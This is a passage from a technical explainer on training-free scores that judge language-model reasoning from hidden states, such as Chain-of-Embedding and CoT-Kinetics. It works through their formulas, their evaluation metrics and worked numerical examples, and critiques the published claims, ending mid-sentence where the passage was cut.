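# Training-free scores of reasoning quality computed from language-model hidden states

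## Hidden states, verification scores and how they are judged

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token it computes a series of internal vectors called hidden states. Since 2024 several groups have proposed formulas that reduce these vectors to a single number meant to indicate how likely an answer is to be right. The formulas use only distances, angles and averages, with no trained classifier, so they take little compute. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that its score, Chain-of-Embedding (CoE), took about a millisecond to compute for answers that had taken the model about 12.6 seconds to generate. *CoT-Kinetics* (Bi, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer.

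### The grid of tokens and layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. An embedding layer, numbered 0, supplies a starting vector for the token. Layer 1 takes that vector and returns a new one of the same length, layer 2 does the same with the result, and so on up to layer L. An output head then converts the last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token comes from that distribution. Bi and colleagues write a single update as

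$$q_k^i = F_i(q_k^{i-1}, W^i),$$

so the state of token k after layer i depends on its state after the layer before. $W^i$ stands for the layer's parameters together with attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens into the current vector. Because of attention, a hidden state late in a trace can reflect everything that came before it.

Each token therefore produces L+1 vectors, and a trace of T tokens produces a grid of T by L+1 vectors. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models that Bi and colleagues tested, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, so a trace of 1,000 tokens yields 29,000 vectors, or about 104 million numbers. A score has to reduce these to one number, and much of the difference between the methods is in what they discard.

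Change within the grid can run in two directions. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, write $h_t^l$ for the hidden state of token t after layer l and define

$$\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,l] = \|h_t^l - h_t^{l-1}\|, \qquad \Delta_{\text{time}}[t,l] = \|h_t^l - h_{t-1}^l\|,$$

where the double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance. $\Delta_{\text{layer}}$ holds the token fixed and moves up one layer; $\Delta_{\text{time}}$ holds the layer fixed and moves along one token. Take vectors of only two numbers. If token 6 has the state (1, 2) after layer 3 and (4, 6) after layer 4, its change across layers is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If token 5 had the state (4, 5) after layer 4, the change across tokens at that layer is 1. Nothing precedes layer 0, so there are T × L changes across layers. Furuya and Tanimura leave out the prompt, so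 nothing precedes the first written token either, and there are (T−1) × (L+1) changes across tokens.

These distances measure different things. Movement across layers shows how far the network transforms its representation of one position. Movement across tokens arises partly because different words have different vectors, so Furuya and Tanimura drop the embedding layer from that measure in their own score, StALT. The distances can also relate differently to correctness, so more movement is not a general sign of good reasoning. Wang and colleagues found more movement across layers in correct answers, whereas *Tracing the Traces* (2025) reports that total movement across tokens is often larger in incorrect ones.

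CoE and CoT-Kinetics average over tokens, then follow the averaged vector from layer to layer. *Tracing the Traces* and *Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follow change along the tokens, and *Beyond Scalars* uses only the final layer. StALT combines both directions.

### Measures from the output probabilities

The output head assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a flat distribution suggests more doubt than a peaked one. Because reading hidden states takes more work, any score based on them ought to outperform simple measures computed from these probabilities.

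Maximum probability is the probability of the most likely token at each position, averaged over the answer. If an answer has three tokens and the top probabilities are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, the measure is their mean, 0.70.

Entropy depends on the whole distribution at a position and equals $-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ in the vocabulary. With three possible tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.80, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11. The entropy of an answer is the average over its positions.

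Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. For written tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.385 and the perplexity is 1.47, roughly as if the model had chosen among one and a half equally likely tokens each time. Wang and colleagues use the name for the average negative logarithm of the *top* probability at each step, without the exponential, which would be 0.385 here. Both versions give the same ranking in their experiments because they used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely token, and taking an exponential never changes an order. With random sampling, the rankings could differ.

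High entropy and high perplexity indicate doubt, so Furuya and Tanimura reverse their signs before comparing them with other scores. They do the same with the number of tokens in the answer, a cruder baseline. All of the probability measures are averages, as are several hidden-state scores, so one fatal error among a thousand confident tokens barely changes them.

### What a verifier is for

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) defines a verifier as an estimate of the probability that a reasoning trace is correct, given the problem. A mechanical check is the natural choice where one exists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers as examples, and also lists learned verifiers, which are models trained to grade answers. Hidden-state scores are for cases where no checker exists and nobody has the labelled data or the time to train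 a grader.

There are at least four things to do with such a score, and they make different demands on it.

- **Abstaining.** A system withholds an answer, or hands it to a person, when the score is low. Scores must be comparable between questions, since one cut-off has to serve an easy sum and a hard proof.
- **Choosing among several answers.** A model answers the same question many times and the verifier picks the best attempt. Only the order within one question counts. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, use their verifier in this way on 64 attempts per problem.
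- **Stopping early.** A system cuts a trace short once the answer looks settled, or once it looks hopeless. The score has to mean something before the trace is complete.
- **Flagging a bad step.** Each step needs a number of its own.

A score can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. For example, a score that tracked only question difficulty would be quite useful for abstaining but useless for choosing among the 64 attempts at a problem, because they would all get the same value. The main published tests cannot rule out that their scores behave this way, because they compare answers to different questions. Wang and colleagues generated one greedy answer per question, and Bi and colleagues set up their evaluation with one score per query. Their results are therefore direct evidence about abstaining but only indirect evidence about choosing.

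### Training-free, label-free, output-free

Papers in this area describe their methods with three terms that are easy to confuse. A score is training-free if it has no parameters fitted by gradient descent or regression. It is label-free if it uses no information about which past answers were right. It is output-free if it uses only hidden states, not the text or the output probabilities.

| Score | Training-free | Label-free | Output-free |
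|---|---|---|---|
| CoE | yes | yes | yes |
| StALT | yes | yes | yes |
| CoT-Kinetics | yes | yes | no, it subtracts output entropy |
| Entropy, perplexity, maximum probability | yes | yes | no |
| CLUE | yes | no, it compares with labelled past answers | yes |
| Probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) | no | no | yes |

CLUE needs labels even though it involves no training. Liang and colleagues call it "training-free, supervised" because it only computes averages, but does so over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect traces that somebody had to mark. Wang and colleagues use "label-free" for a stricter situation, in which a developer urgently needs to evaluate a model on many questions collected from the web and has no staff to write reference answers.

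Even the label-free scores depend partly on labels. Wang and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers from one model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, found that correct ones had larger distances and smaller angles between layers, and set the signs in their formula to match. Furuya and Tanimura also designed StALT after inspecting marked answers. Computing the score for a new answer takes no labels, but using it on another model assumes that the direction of the effect stays the same. Choosing the weight on CoT-Kinetics' entropy term by checking which value ranks answers best also uses labels.

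### AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR

To test a score, researchers collect answers, mark each one right or wrong, and measure how well the score separates the right answers from the wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Bi and colleagues define it as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher score.

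| Answer | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.8 | no |
| C | 0.7 | yes |
| D | 0.4 | yes |
| E | 0.2 | no |

Pairing each of the three correct answers (A, C and D) with each of the two incorrect ones (B and E) gives six pairs. A ranks above both B and E, while C and D each rank above E but below B. The correct answer ranks higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 66.7%.

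Guessing gives 50%. A value below that means the score is informative but has the wrong sign. For example, Wang and colleagues report 38.4% for CoE-R, the simpler of their two scores, on mathematics problems answered by Qwen1.5-7B. Reversing its sign would give 61.6%, but a user without labels could not know to do this.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at 95% recall, which is the share of incorrect answers that pass when the cut-off is just low enough for 95% of the correct answers to pass. Lower is better, and a random score gets about 95%. The example has only three correct answers, so all three must pass to reach 95% recall, and the cut-off has to drop just below 0.4 to include D. Of the two incorrect answers, B then passes and E does not, so FPR95 is 50%.

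This measure depends heavily on the few correct answers with the lowest scores, and it changes in large steps when there are few wrong answers. For a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Bi and colleagues report false positive rates of 76.2% for CoT-Kinetics and 77.4% for both CoE scores. Every rate they list for that model and dataset is a multiple of 1/84, which suggests that the model gave 84 wrong answers. If so, 76.2% and 77.4% differ by one answer.

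AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, emphasizes the answers that the score ranks highest. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. In the example, precision is 1/1 when the list is accepted down to A, 2/3 down to C and 3/4 down to D. The average of these three values, a common approximation to the area, is 80.6%.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a random score earns an AUPR about equal to the share of correct answers, here 60%. In the GSM8K test, random scores reached an AUPR of 93.2% and CoT-Kinetics 94.0%, because the model got most of the problems right. The AUROC values of 49.5% and 61.6% show the gain more fairly. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, random scores for a 1.5-billion-parameter model had an AUPR of only 25.8%. Wang and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparisons between subject areas because the ratio of right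 to wrong answers does not affect it.

### A ranking still needs a threshold

AUROC measures only how the scores rank the answers, so multiplying every score in the table by a thousand would leave it at 66.7%. A system that has to accept or reject an answer also needs a threshold. Wang and colleagues include one in their problem statement, where an answer counts as correct if its score exceeds the threshold. A high AUROC doesn't show where to set the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.75 accepts A and B, one of which is correct. A threshold of 0.3 accepts the first four answers, three of which are correct. We can tell that 0.3 is the better choice only because the table shows which answers are correct.

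To compute FPR95, Bi and colleagues search for the threshold at which recall is closest to 95%. Recall is unknown until somebody has marked the answers, so this threshold doesn't help in practice.

Picking the best of several attempts requires no threshold. A system can also withhold the lowest-scoring fifth of its answers, but the error rate among the rest remains unknown. CLUE uses labels to make a yes-or-no decision directly, based on whether a trace is closer to the average success or the average failure. CoE, CoT-Kinetics and StALT are "label-free" in how they rank answers, but turning the ranking into a decision with a known error rate will normally require a labelled sample, and probably a new one for each model.

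### Whole traces and single steps

CoE averages the hidden states of all output tokens, and CoT-Kinetics averages those of all tokens in the reasoning part. Each gives one number per answer or trace, which is tested against a single label for whether the final answer was right. Bi and colleagues want to measure the soundness of the reasoning and stress that a flawed trace can end in a correct answer. However, they count such a trace as correct in all three of their metrics. Their results show that the score helps to predict right answers, but final-answer labels cannot test whether it also detects sound reasoning.

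Neither CoE nor CoT-Kinetics was designed to judge single steps. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* specifies that a stepwise verifier should give the probability that each step is correct, given that all earlier steps are. Multiplying these gives the probability that the whole trace is correct, so three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give about 0.41. The usual training labels for such a verifier stop at the first wrong step, because "correct given that all earlier steps are correct" has no clear meaning after that. CoE and CoT-Kinetics values are not probabilities, so they would have to be converted before being multiplied in this way. Each value would also have to be computed from the few dozen tokens of one paragraph, where an average is much noisier than over a trace of thousands. Testing the scores on single steps would also require someone to mark every step.

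## Chain-of-Embedding: distance and angle across layers

Chain-of-Embedding, which Wang and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, scores how an answer's hidden states change across layers. It averages the hidden states over tokens at each layer, which gives L+1 points, one per layer. It then measures the distance and the angle between neighbouring points, divides each by the distance or angle between the first point and the last, and averages over the layers. The method has two scores, CoE-R and CoE-C, which combine distance and angle differently.

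### One averaged vector per layer

Write $z_l^t$ for the hidden state of output token t after layer l. The averaged state of layer l is

$$h_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_l^t,$$

and the trajectory is the chain $h_0 \to h_1 \to \dots \to h_L$. For a 28-layer model and an answer of 1,000 tokens, this turns 29,000 vectors into 29. A program can keep a running sum for each layer while the model writes, so it never has to store the full grid.

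Wang and colleagues call $h_0$ the input state, which is slightly misleading because $h_0$ is the average embedding of the answer's tokens and contains nothing from the question. In the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models they tested, the embedding layer adds no position information, so $h_0$ depends only on which tokens the answer contains and how often each appears. The trajectory therefore runs from this average to the model's final representation of the answer.

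Averaging also loses the order of the tokens, so shuffling the columns of the grid would leave every $h_l$ unchanged. This could matter for long solutions. Sun, Dong and colleagues report in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* that correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems follow similar trajectories in the early steps and diverge in the late ones. In a plain average, a difference confined to the last tenth of an answer shrinks to a tenth of its size. Opposite movements also cancel. If one token's state moves a unit to the right between two layers and another's moves a unit to the left, their average doesn't change.

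### Measuring the trajectory

Between two neighbouring layers, Wang and colleagues measure the straight-line distance M and the angle A:

$$M(h_l,h_{l+1}) = \|h_{l+1}-h_l\|, \qquad A(h_l,h_{l+1}) = \arccos\frac{h_{l+1}\cdot h_l}{\|h_{l+1}\|\,\|h_l\|}.$$

The angle between two vectors depends only on their directions from the origin, not their lengths. For example, (0, 2) and (0, 3) are one unit apart, but the angle between them is zero because they point the same way.

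An answer whose first and last states lie far apart will have a long trajectory however directly it gets there. To remove this effect, Wang and colleagues divide every distance by $M(h_0,h_L)$ and every angle by $A(h_0,h_L)$ before averaging. Since neither divisor changes from layer to layer, it can come out of the sum:

$$\text{Mag} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\frac{M(h_l,h_{l+1})}{M(h_0,h_L)} = \frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{\text{path length}}{\text{straight-line distance}}.$$

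Geographers call this ratio sinuosity and use it to describe how much a river winds. It is 1 for a direct route and larger for any other, so the distance feature is at least 1/L.

The angle feature, Ang, has the same form. It is the sum of the angles between the states of neighbouring layers, divided by L times the angle between the first and last states. Its minimum is also 1/L, because the angles between neighbouring states cannot add up to less than the angle between the first and last.

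The factor 1/L does not change the ranking of answers from one model, but it makes values hard to compare between models of different depth. For example, a perfectly direct trajectory has a distance feature of 0.036 in a 28-layer model and 0.0125 in an 80-layer model.

For example, a model with three layers and two-dimensional hidden states might have the averaged states (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3).

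| Layers | Distance M | Angle A | M cos A | M sin A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.000 | 45° | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.414 | 45° | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 to 3 | 1.000 | 0° | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Sum | 3.414 | 90° | 2.707 | 1.707 |

The first and last states are √10 ≈ 3.162 apart, so the path is 1.080 times as long as the straight line and the distance feature is 1.080/3 = 0.360. The three angles add up to 90°, the angle between the first and last states, because the trajectory never turns back. The angle feature is therefore 1/3 = 0.333. The last two columns are for CoE-C.

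### CoE-R: one ratio minus the other

In the real-valued score, Wang and colleagues subtract the angle feature from the distance feature:

$$\text{CoE-R} = \text{Mag} - \text{Ang} = \frac{1}{L}\left(\frac{\text{path length}}{\text{straight-line distance}} - \frac{\text{sum of the angles}}{\text{angle between first and last states}}\right).$$

The example gives 0.360 − 0.333 = 0.027. If the states had moved steadily along a straight line that did not pass through the origin, both ratios would have been 1 and CoE-R would have been zero. A positive value means the trajectory makes a bigger detour in distance than in direction.

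Wang and colleagues accept that combining these two quantities may look meaningless, but argue that only the relative trend of the score matters. However, the subtraction sets a weight between them, which affects the trend. For example, if the distance ratio varied between 1.5 and 2 across a model's answers while the angle ratio varied between 3 and 9, CoE-R would rank the answers almost entirely by angle. Wang and colleagues recognise this problem and designed CoE-C so that an abnormally large value of one feature would obscure the other less.

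### CoE-C: adding arrows

For the complex-valued score, each pair of neighbouring layers becomes an arrow in a plane, with length M and direction A. Wang and colleagues write the arrows as complex numbers, add them, divide by L and take the length of the result:

$$\text{CoE-C} = \frac{1}{L}\sqrt{\Big(\sum_{l} M_l\cos A_l\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_{l} M_l\sin A_l\Big)^2},$$

where $M_l$ and $A_l$ are short for $M(h_l,h_{l+1})$ and $A(h_l,h_{l+1})$. With the sums from the table, this is √(2.707² + 1.707²)/3 = 1.067.

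This plane has nothing to do with the space of hidden states. The arrows do not trace the trajectory, and their sum is not the displacement from the first layer to the last. What the score measures is easier to see after splitting it into two factors:

$$\text{CoE-C} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{L}\sum_l M_l}_{\text{average distance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\left|\sum_l M_l e^{iA_l}\right|}{\sum_l M_l}}_{\text{agreement of the angles}}.$$

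The second factor, the agreement, is 1 when all the angles are equal and smaller when they differ. In the example, the average distance is 1.138 and the agreement is 0.937. So CoE-C is higher when the vector moves far between layers, and lower when some layers turn it much more than others.

### The printed formula and the pseudocode disagree

The CoE-C formula in the paper's main text uses raw distances. The appendix pseudocode divides each distance by $M(h_0,h_L)$, as in CoE-R, and this lowers the example's score from 1.067 to 0.337. Neither version divides the angles. Wang and colleagues do not say which version produced their published results, so anyone reproducing them has to check the released code or report results for both versions.

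Dividing by the endpoint distance can change the ranking, because that distance differs from answer to answer. The table shows what happens to the scores when some of the example's states become twice as long without changing direction.

| Change to the example | CoE-R | CoE-C, printed formula | CoE-C, pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.027 | 1.067 | 0.337 |
| All four states doubled | 0.027 | 2.134 | 0.337 |
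| Only the two middle states doubled | 0.306 | 1.938 | 0.613 |

When every hidden state is doubled, the trajectory keeps its shape and only the printed CoE-C score changes. This sensitivity to scale is a drawback if the overall length of the vectors depends on incidental features of the model or the wording, but it could help if the length carries information. Zhang, Ding and colleagues argue in *The Tell-Tale Norm* that the length of the hidden states signals how intensively a model is reasoning. If so, some of the printed formula's accuracy may come from scale, and the pseudocode version would lose that part.

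### The discovery analysis on Qwen2-7B

The comparison that set the signs in these formulas used Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model released in 2024, and four datasets:

- MATH, with 5,000 competition problems
- TheoremQA, with 800 questions that apply theorems from mathematics, computer science, physics and finance
- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects
- the English part of Belebele, with 900 questions on short reading passages

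The model could write up to 2,048 tokens per answer, and Wang and colleagues graded the answers by exact match. Correct answers had larger distances and smaller angles than incorrect ones on all four datasets.

The pattern held across four different tests, which suggests that it is not specific to mathematics. But all four tests used the same model, and its answers were short compared with the traces of later reasoning models. The model also answered each question only once, so the pattern might partly reflect question difficulty.

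The effect is also much weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest when they write that the distributions of correct and incorrect answers "do not overlap". If that were true in the direction they describe, a score that adds distance and subtracts angle should separate the two groups almost perfectly. For the same model, however, they report an AUROC for CoE-R of 63.1% on MMLU and 71.9% on Belebele. If the scores of both groups followed normal curves of equal width, the curves would share about 81% of their area on MMLU and 68% on Belebele. The averages differ, but many incorrect answers have trajectories just like those of correct ones.

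The plotted features may have been on a different scale from the ones in the formulas. The plots smooth the points with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, which spreads each answer out with a standard deviation of 1 in both features. Two smoothed groups would look separate only if the gap between them were several times larger than 1. In a 28-layer model, even a gap of 1 in the distance feature means that the two groups' winding ratios differ by 28.

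### One possible cause for both findings

Longer paths and smaller angles may not be independent evidence, because both could come from a single difference in the length of the middle states. A transformer layer adds an update to the vector it receives. An update of length 1 at right angles to (1, 0) turns it by 45°, while the same update turns (10, 0) by only 5.7°. If the middle layers hold longer vectors when an answer is correct, the angles there will tend to be smaller, and the trajectory will tend to travel further out and back, which raises the distance feature. In the last row of the table above, longer middle states raised CoE-R from 0.027 to 0.306 without changing the direction of any state.

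Wang and colleagues come close to this explanation. They projected the trajectories onto two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. In this projection, the trajectories of correct answers made a wider detour on average. The middle states of incorrect answers lay closer to the origin, which Wang and colleagues give as the reason for those answers' larger angles.

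The projection is weak evidence for that, because PCA normally moves the origin to the average of the data, whereas CoE measures angles from the zero vector. Comparing the lengths of the original hidden states would test this more directly. If length explained most of the effect, a simpler score based on the length of the middle states might do as well as CoE.

### The comparison with fast and slow thinking

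Wang and colleagues based their hypothesis on an analogy with human psychology. Dual-process theories distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (system 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (system 2). They write that people who answer correctly tend to have used system 2 and followed a longer path of thought, while people who answer wrongly have often jumped to a conclusion. Earlier studies had found that the lower layers of a language model encode word forms and grammar and the higher layers encode meaning. Combining these ideas, Wang and colleagues treat the sequence of layers as the model's "latent thinking path" and assume that this path may differ between right and wrong answers.

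The analogy correctly suggested that the trajectories of right and wrong answers would differ on average. It doesn't support the further idea that a correct answer involved more deliberation. Every token passes through the same L layers whether the answer is right or wrong, and a larger distance between two vectors doesn't mean that the model spent more time or computation. The nearest equivalent to thinking for longer is writing more tokens before answering, but CoE averages over tokens rather than counting them.

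The angle result doesn't follow from the analogy either. Correct answers turned less than incorrect ones, although one might expect them to turn more if careful thought takes a winding route. Wang and colleagues describe the longer paths of correct answers as more convoluted and the larger angles of incorrect answers as more unstable, so the analogy could have been made to fit larger angles in either group. A sharper test would use questions with a tempting wrong answer, where psychologists have good reason to think that intuition and deliberation lead to different responses, and check whether the tempting answers have the short trajectories.

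### How CoE-C responds to one outlying distance

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for preferring CoE-C. Correct answers tend to have larger distances, so an incorrect answer with one abnormally large distance can be mistaken for a correct one. They prove that CoE-C is no more sensitive to such an outlier than CoE-R.

The bound is correct and has a shorter proof than the paper's. Suppose that one distance grows by δ while everything else stays the same, with distances in the same units for both scores. CoE-R then rises by δ/L. For CoE-C, the new sum of arrows is the old sum plus an arrow of length δ. By the triangle inequality, the length of the sum grows by at most δ, so CoE-C rises by at most δ/L.

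The difference is often small, though. In the example, if both scores use raw distances, adding 1 to a distance raises CoE-R by 0.333. It raises CoE-C by 0.327 if the distance is between layers 1 and 2, and by 0.294 if it is between layers 2 and 3, where the angle is furthest from the others. CoE-C's protection against an outlier depends on the outlier's arrow pointing away from the rest, so there is hardly any when the angles are similar.

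The proof also requires CoE-R and CoE-C to measure distance in the same units. CoE-R divides distances by $M(h_0,h_L)$, but the printed CoE-C does not. If the first and last states are 50 units apart, one extra unit of distance raises CoE-R by 0.02/L and the printed CoE-C by nearly 1/L. The proof therefore supports the pseudocode version of CoE-C, not the printed one.

Even with equal units, a smaller reaction does not necessarily mean a better ranking, because AUROC ignores the scale of a score. The ranking depends on how large the reaction is relative to the score's normal spread, which the proof does not cover.

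Wang and colleagues cite Qwen1.5-7B as practical confirmation. On the mathematics problems where CoE-R ranked this model's answers worse than chance, CoE-C reached an AUROC of 77.2%. But the distance feature alone scored 74.9% on the same problems, so outlying distances can hardly explain CoE-R's below-chance result, and the angle term must have caused it.

The angle term can become too large when its divisor, the angle between the first and last states, is small. Suppose that 28 layers each turn the vector by 10°, for a total of 280°. If the first and last states are 90° apart, the angle ratio is 3.1. If they are only 5° apart, the ratio is 56 and outweighs the distance ratio. CoE-C does not divide by this angle, which may contribute more to its stability than the property that Wang and colleagues proved. They do not report the endpoint angles for Qwen1.5-7B, so this is a guess.

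### Whether CoE-C falls as the angles grow

CoE-R falls when any angle between neighbouring layers grows while the endpoints stay fixed. Wang and colleagues argue that in practice CoE-C behaves the same way, and therefore agrees with the finding that correct answers have smaller angles. Their argument that CoE-C rises with distance is sound, because they found that more than 98% of the angles lay between 0° and 90°. Arrows within that range never point against each other, so lengthening one always lengthens the sum.

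For angle the claim holds only under a condition. Adding the same amount to every angle rotates all the arrows together, and the length of their sum does not change. The formula shows this directly once the squares are multiplied out:

$$L^2\,\text{CoE-C}^2 = \sum_l M_l^2 + 2\sum_{k<l} M_k M_l\cos(A_k-A_l).$$

CoE-C depends on the angles only through their differences. A trajectory that turns by 10° at every layer therefore gets the same CoE-C as one that turns by 60° at every layer, if their distances match.

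This can happen with real trajectories. For example, two trajectories can each consist of three steps of length 1 around a circle centred on the origin, with radius 1 for the first and radius 2 for the second. Each step turns the vector by 60° on the small circle and by about 29° on the large one. The printed CoE-C is exactly 1 for both. The pseudocode version gives the trajectory with the larger angles a higher score, 0.50 against 0.36, because its endpoints are closer together.

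When a single angle changes, the direction of the effect depends on where that angle stands relative to the others. With Θ for the direction of the summed arrow,

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{CoE-C}}{\partial A_l} = -\frac{M_l}{L}\sin(A_l-\Theta).$$

For angles between 0° and 90°, increasing one angle lowers CoE-C if that angle is already larger than Θ and raises it if the angle is smaller. In the running example, Θ is 32°. Raising the last angle from 0° to 45°, with the distances and endpoints held fixed as in Wang and colleagues' derivation, makes all three angles equal. This raises CoE-C from 1.067 to 1.138 but lowers CoE-R from 0.027 to −0.140.

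To rule out such cases, Wang and colleagues assume that when an angle departs from what is normal for its class, it usually changes by a large amount. A large enough increase would make the angle larger than the others and lower CoE-C. They justify the assumption by saying that angles often differ more between correct and incorrect answers than within one trajectory. But if the angles within each trajectory are close together and the two groups are far apart, then moving from a correct answer to an incorrect one raises most of the angles together, and a shared rise does not change CoE-C.

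CoE-C is more accurately described as an average distance that is reduced when the angles differ. The reduction is small when the angles are similar. In all eight of Wang and colleagues' comparisons on Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, the AUROC of the distance feature alone was within two points of CoE-C's.

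## CoT-Kinetics: movement, change of movement and entropy

CoT-Kinetics, which Bi and colleagues proposed in May 2025, applies CoE's approach to reasoning models. It adds up how far the averaged hidden state moves from layer to layer and how much that movement changes, then subtracts a multiple of the output entropy. Bi and colleagues picture the averaged state as a particle moved by the model's layers. They call the resulting score an energy and intend it to measure whether the reasoning is sound.

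### The formula

Reasoning models mark the start and end of their reasoning with special tokens, and CoT-Kinetics averages over only the K tokens between these markers:

$$\bar q^i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k^i.$$

CoE also includes the tokens of the final answer. Bi and colleagues leave them out because they think a score for the whole output mostly reflects whether the final answer is right, which hides weaknesses in the reasoning. The averaging loses the order of the tokens and lets opposite movements cancel, just as in CoE, so their claim that it preserves the core meaning "without information loss" cannot be true.

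Write $d^i = \bar q^i - \bar q^{i-1}$ for the displacement at layer i. It is the average update that the layer makes to the reasoning tokens. The score uses two lengths:

$$\tau^i = \|d^i\|, \qquad \kappa^i = \|d^i - d^{i-1}\|.$$

The first, which Bi and colleagues call "semantic momentum energy", is the distance between neighbouring layers. The second, "semantic curvature energy", is the difference between one layer's displacement and the next. Both are then divided by D, the distance between the first and last averaged states, which gives

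$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{CoT}} = \sum_i \frac{\tau^i + \kappa^i}{D} - \gamma\,\mathcal{H}(p).$$

$\mathcal{H}(p)$ is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution and γ is a weight. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, with averaged states (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3).

| Layers | Displacement | Movement τ | Change in displacement | Length of change κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
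| 0 to 1 | (0, 1) | 1.000 | none yet | none yet |
| 1 to 2 | (−1, 1) | 1.414 | (−1, 0) | 1.000 |
| 2 to 3 | (0, 1) | 1.000 | (1, 0) | 1.000 |
| Sum | | 3.414 | | 2.000 |

The first and last states are 3.162 apart, so the movement terms contribute 1.080 and the change terms 0.632, for a total of 1.712. If the entropy were 0.3 and γ were 1, the energy would be 1.412.

### Why high movement and low entropy should be good signs

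Bi and colleagues interpret large movement as a sign that the model is exploring meaningfully and has not stalled. They see large changes of movement as correction, with the model refining its course instead of following a rigid or mistaken path. They take low entropy to mean that the model has resolved the uncertainty the question created.

κ compares the updates of neighbouring layers, averaged over the whole trace. It doesn't directly measure "correction" in the sense of finding and revising a mistake, because a model revises a step by writing more tokens. Backtracking might still affect κ indirectly, if the layers process the tokens written while backtracking differently from other tokens. Bi and colleagues do not test whether traces with more revisions have a higher κ.

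The formula also cannot distinguish useful correction from aimless movement. Suppose the averaged states lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. The movement terms add up to 3, the change terms are zero and D is 3, so the sum before subtracting entropy is 1. If the positions are 0, 1, 0 and 1 instead, the movement terms still add up to 3, but each of the two reversals has a κ of 2 and D is only 1. The sum rises to 7, even though the trajectory goes back and forth and ends closer to where it started.

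Jiang and colleagues interpret changes of direction in the opposite way, treating sharp turns as a sign of hesitation and associating them with wrong answers. Both findings can be true, because they measure turns from token to token in the final layer. But it is easy to describe a winding trajectory as either flexible or unstable, so such explanations are little help in predicting whether a new measure should rise or fall with correctness.

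The entropy term is easier to justify, as a sign of doubt. Bi and colleagues also treat entropy as an indirect measure of the question's difficulty. Such a measure is more useful for deciding when to abstain than for choosing among several answers to the same question.

### What the formula adds to CoE

The movement term is CoE's distance feature without the division by the number of layers. Since that number is fixed for any one model, the only change that matters within a model is which tokens go into the average.

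The other parts do differ:

| | CoE-R | CoT-Kinetics |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the average | whole answer | reasoning only |
| Distance between layers | adds the average | adds the sum |
| Angle between neighbouring states | subtracts it | does not use it |
| Change between neighbouring displacements | does not use it | adds it |
| Output entropy | does not use it | subtracts a multiple of it |

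Turns in the trajectory lower the CoE-R score but raise the CoT-Kinetics score. The two scores measure different kinds of turn, so they don't strictly contradict each other. CoE compares the directions of two states as seen from the origin, and κ compares two movements. A trajectory far from the origin can zigzag sharply while the direction of its states hardly changes.

Like CoE, CoT-Kinetics is sensitive to the length of the middle state vectors. Doubling the two middle vectors in the example raises the sum of the movement and change terms from 1.712 to 4.007. If correct answers have longer vectors in the middle layers, the score could distinguish them from incorrect answers even if no exploration or correction took place.

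### How much new information κ contains

The change term is closely tied to the movement terms. Two displacements of lengths 3 and 4 differ by 1 if they point the same way, by 5 if they are at right angles and by 7 if they point in opposite directions. In general,

$$|\tau^i - \tau^{i-1}| \le \kappa^i \le \tau^i + \tau^{i-1}.$$

By these limits, the κ terms over all layers add up to at most twice the length of the trajectory. The sum of movement and change is therefore between one and three times CoE's ratio of path length to straight-line distance. In the example, it is 1.6 times that ratio.

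Within these limits, κ depends on the angle θ between the two displacements:

$$(\kappa^i)^2 = (\tau^i)^2 + (\tau^{i-1})^2 - 2\,\tau^i\tau^{i-1}\cos\theta.$$

If neighbouring displacements were always perpendicular, the last term would be zero and the movement terms alone would determine κ. Real trajectories may be close to this case, because unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. Bi and colleagues do not report the angles, but they found that the two terms, used separately, ranked one model's answers about equally well.

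### Acceleration, not curvature

In geometry, curvature measures how much a path changes direction per unit of distance, so a straight line has zero curvature. The term κ is closer to an acceleration, because it also responds to changes of speed. For example, states at positions 0, 1, 3 and 4 on a line have displacements of 1, 2 and 1, so both κ values are 1 even though the path never bends.

Jiang and colleagues use a discrete version of the geometric definition. With velocity v, the displacement at one point, and acceleration a, the change to the next displacement, their formula is

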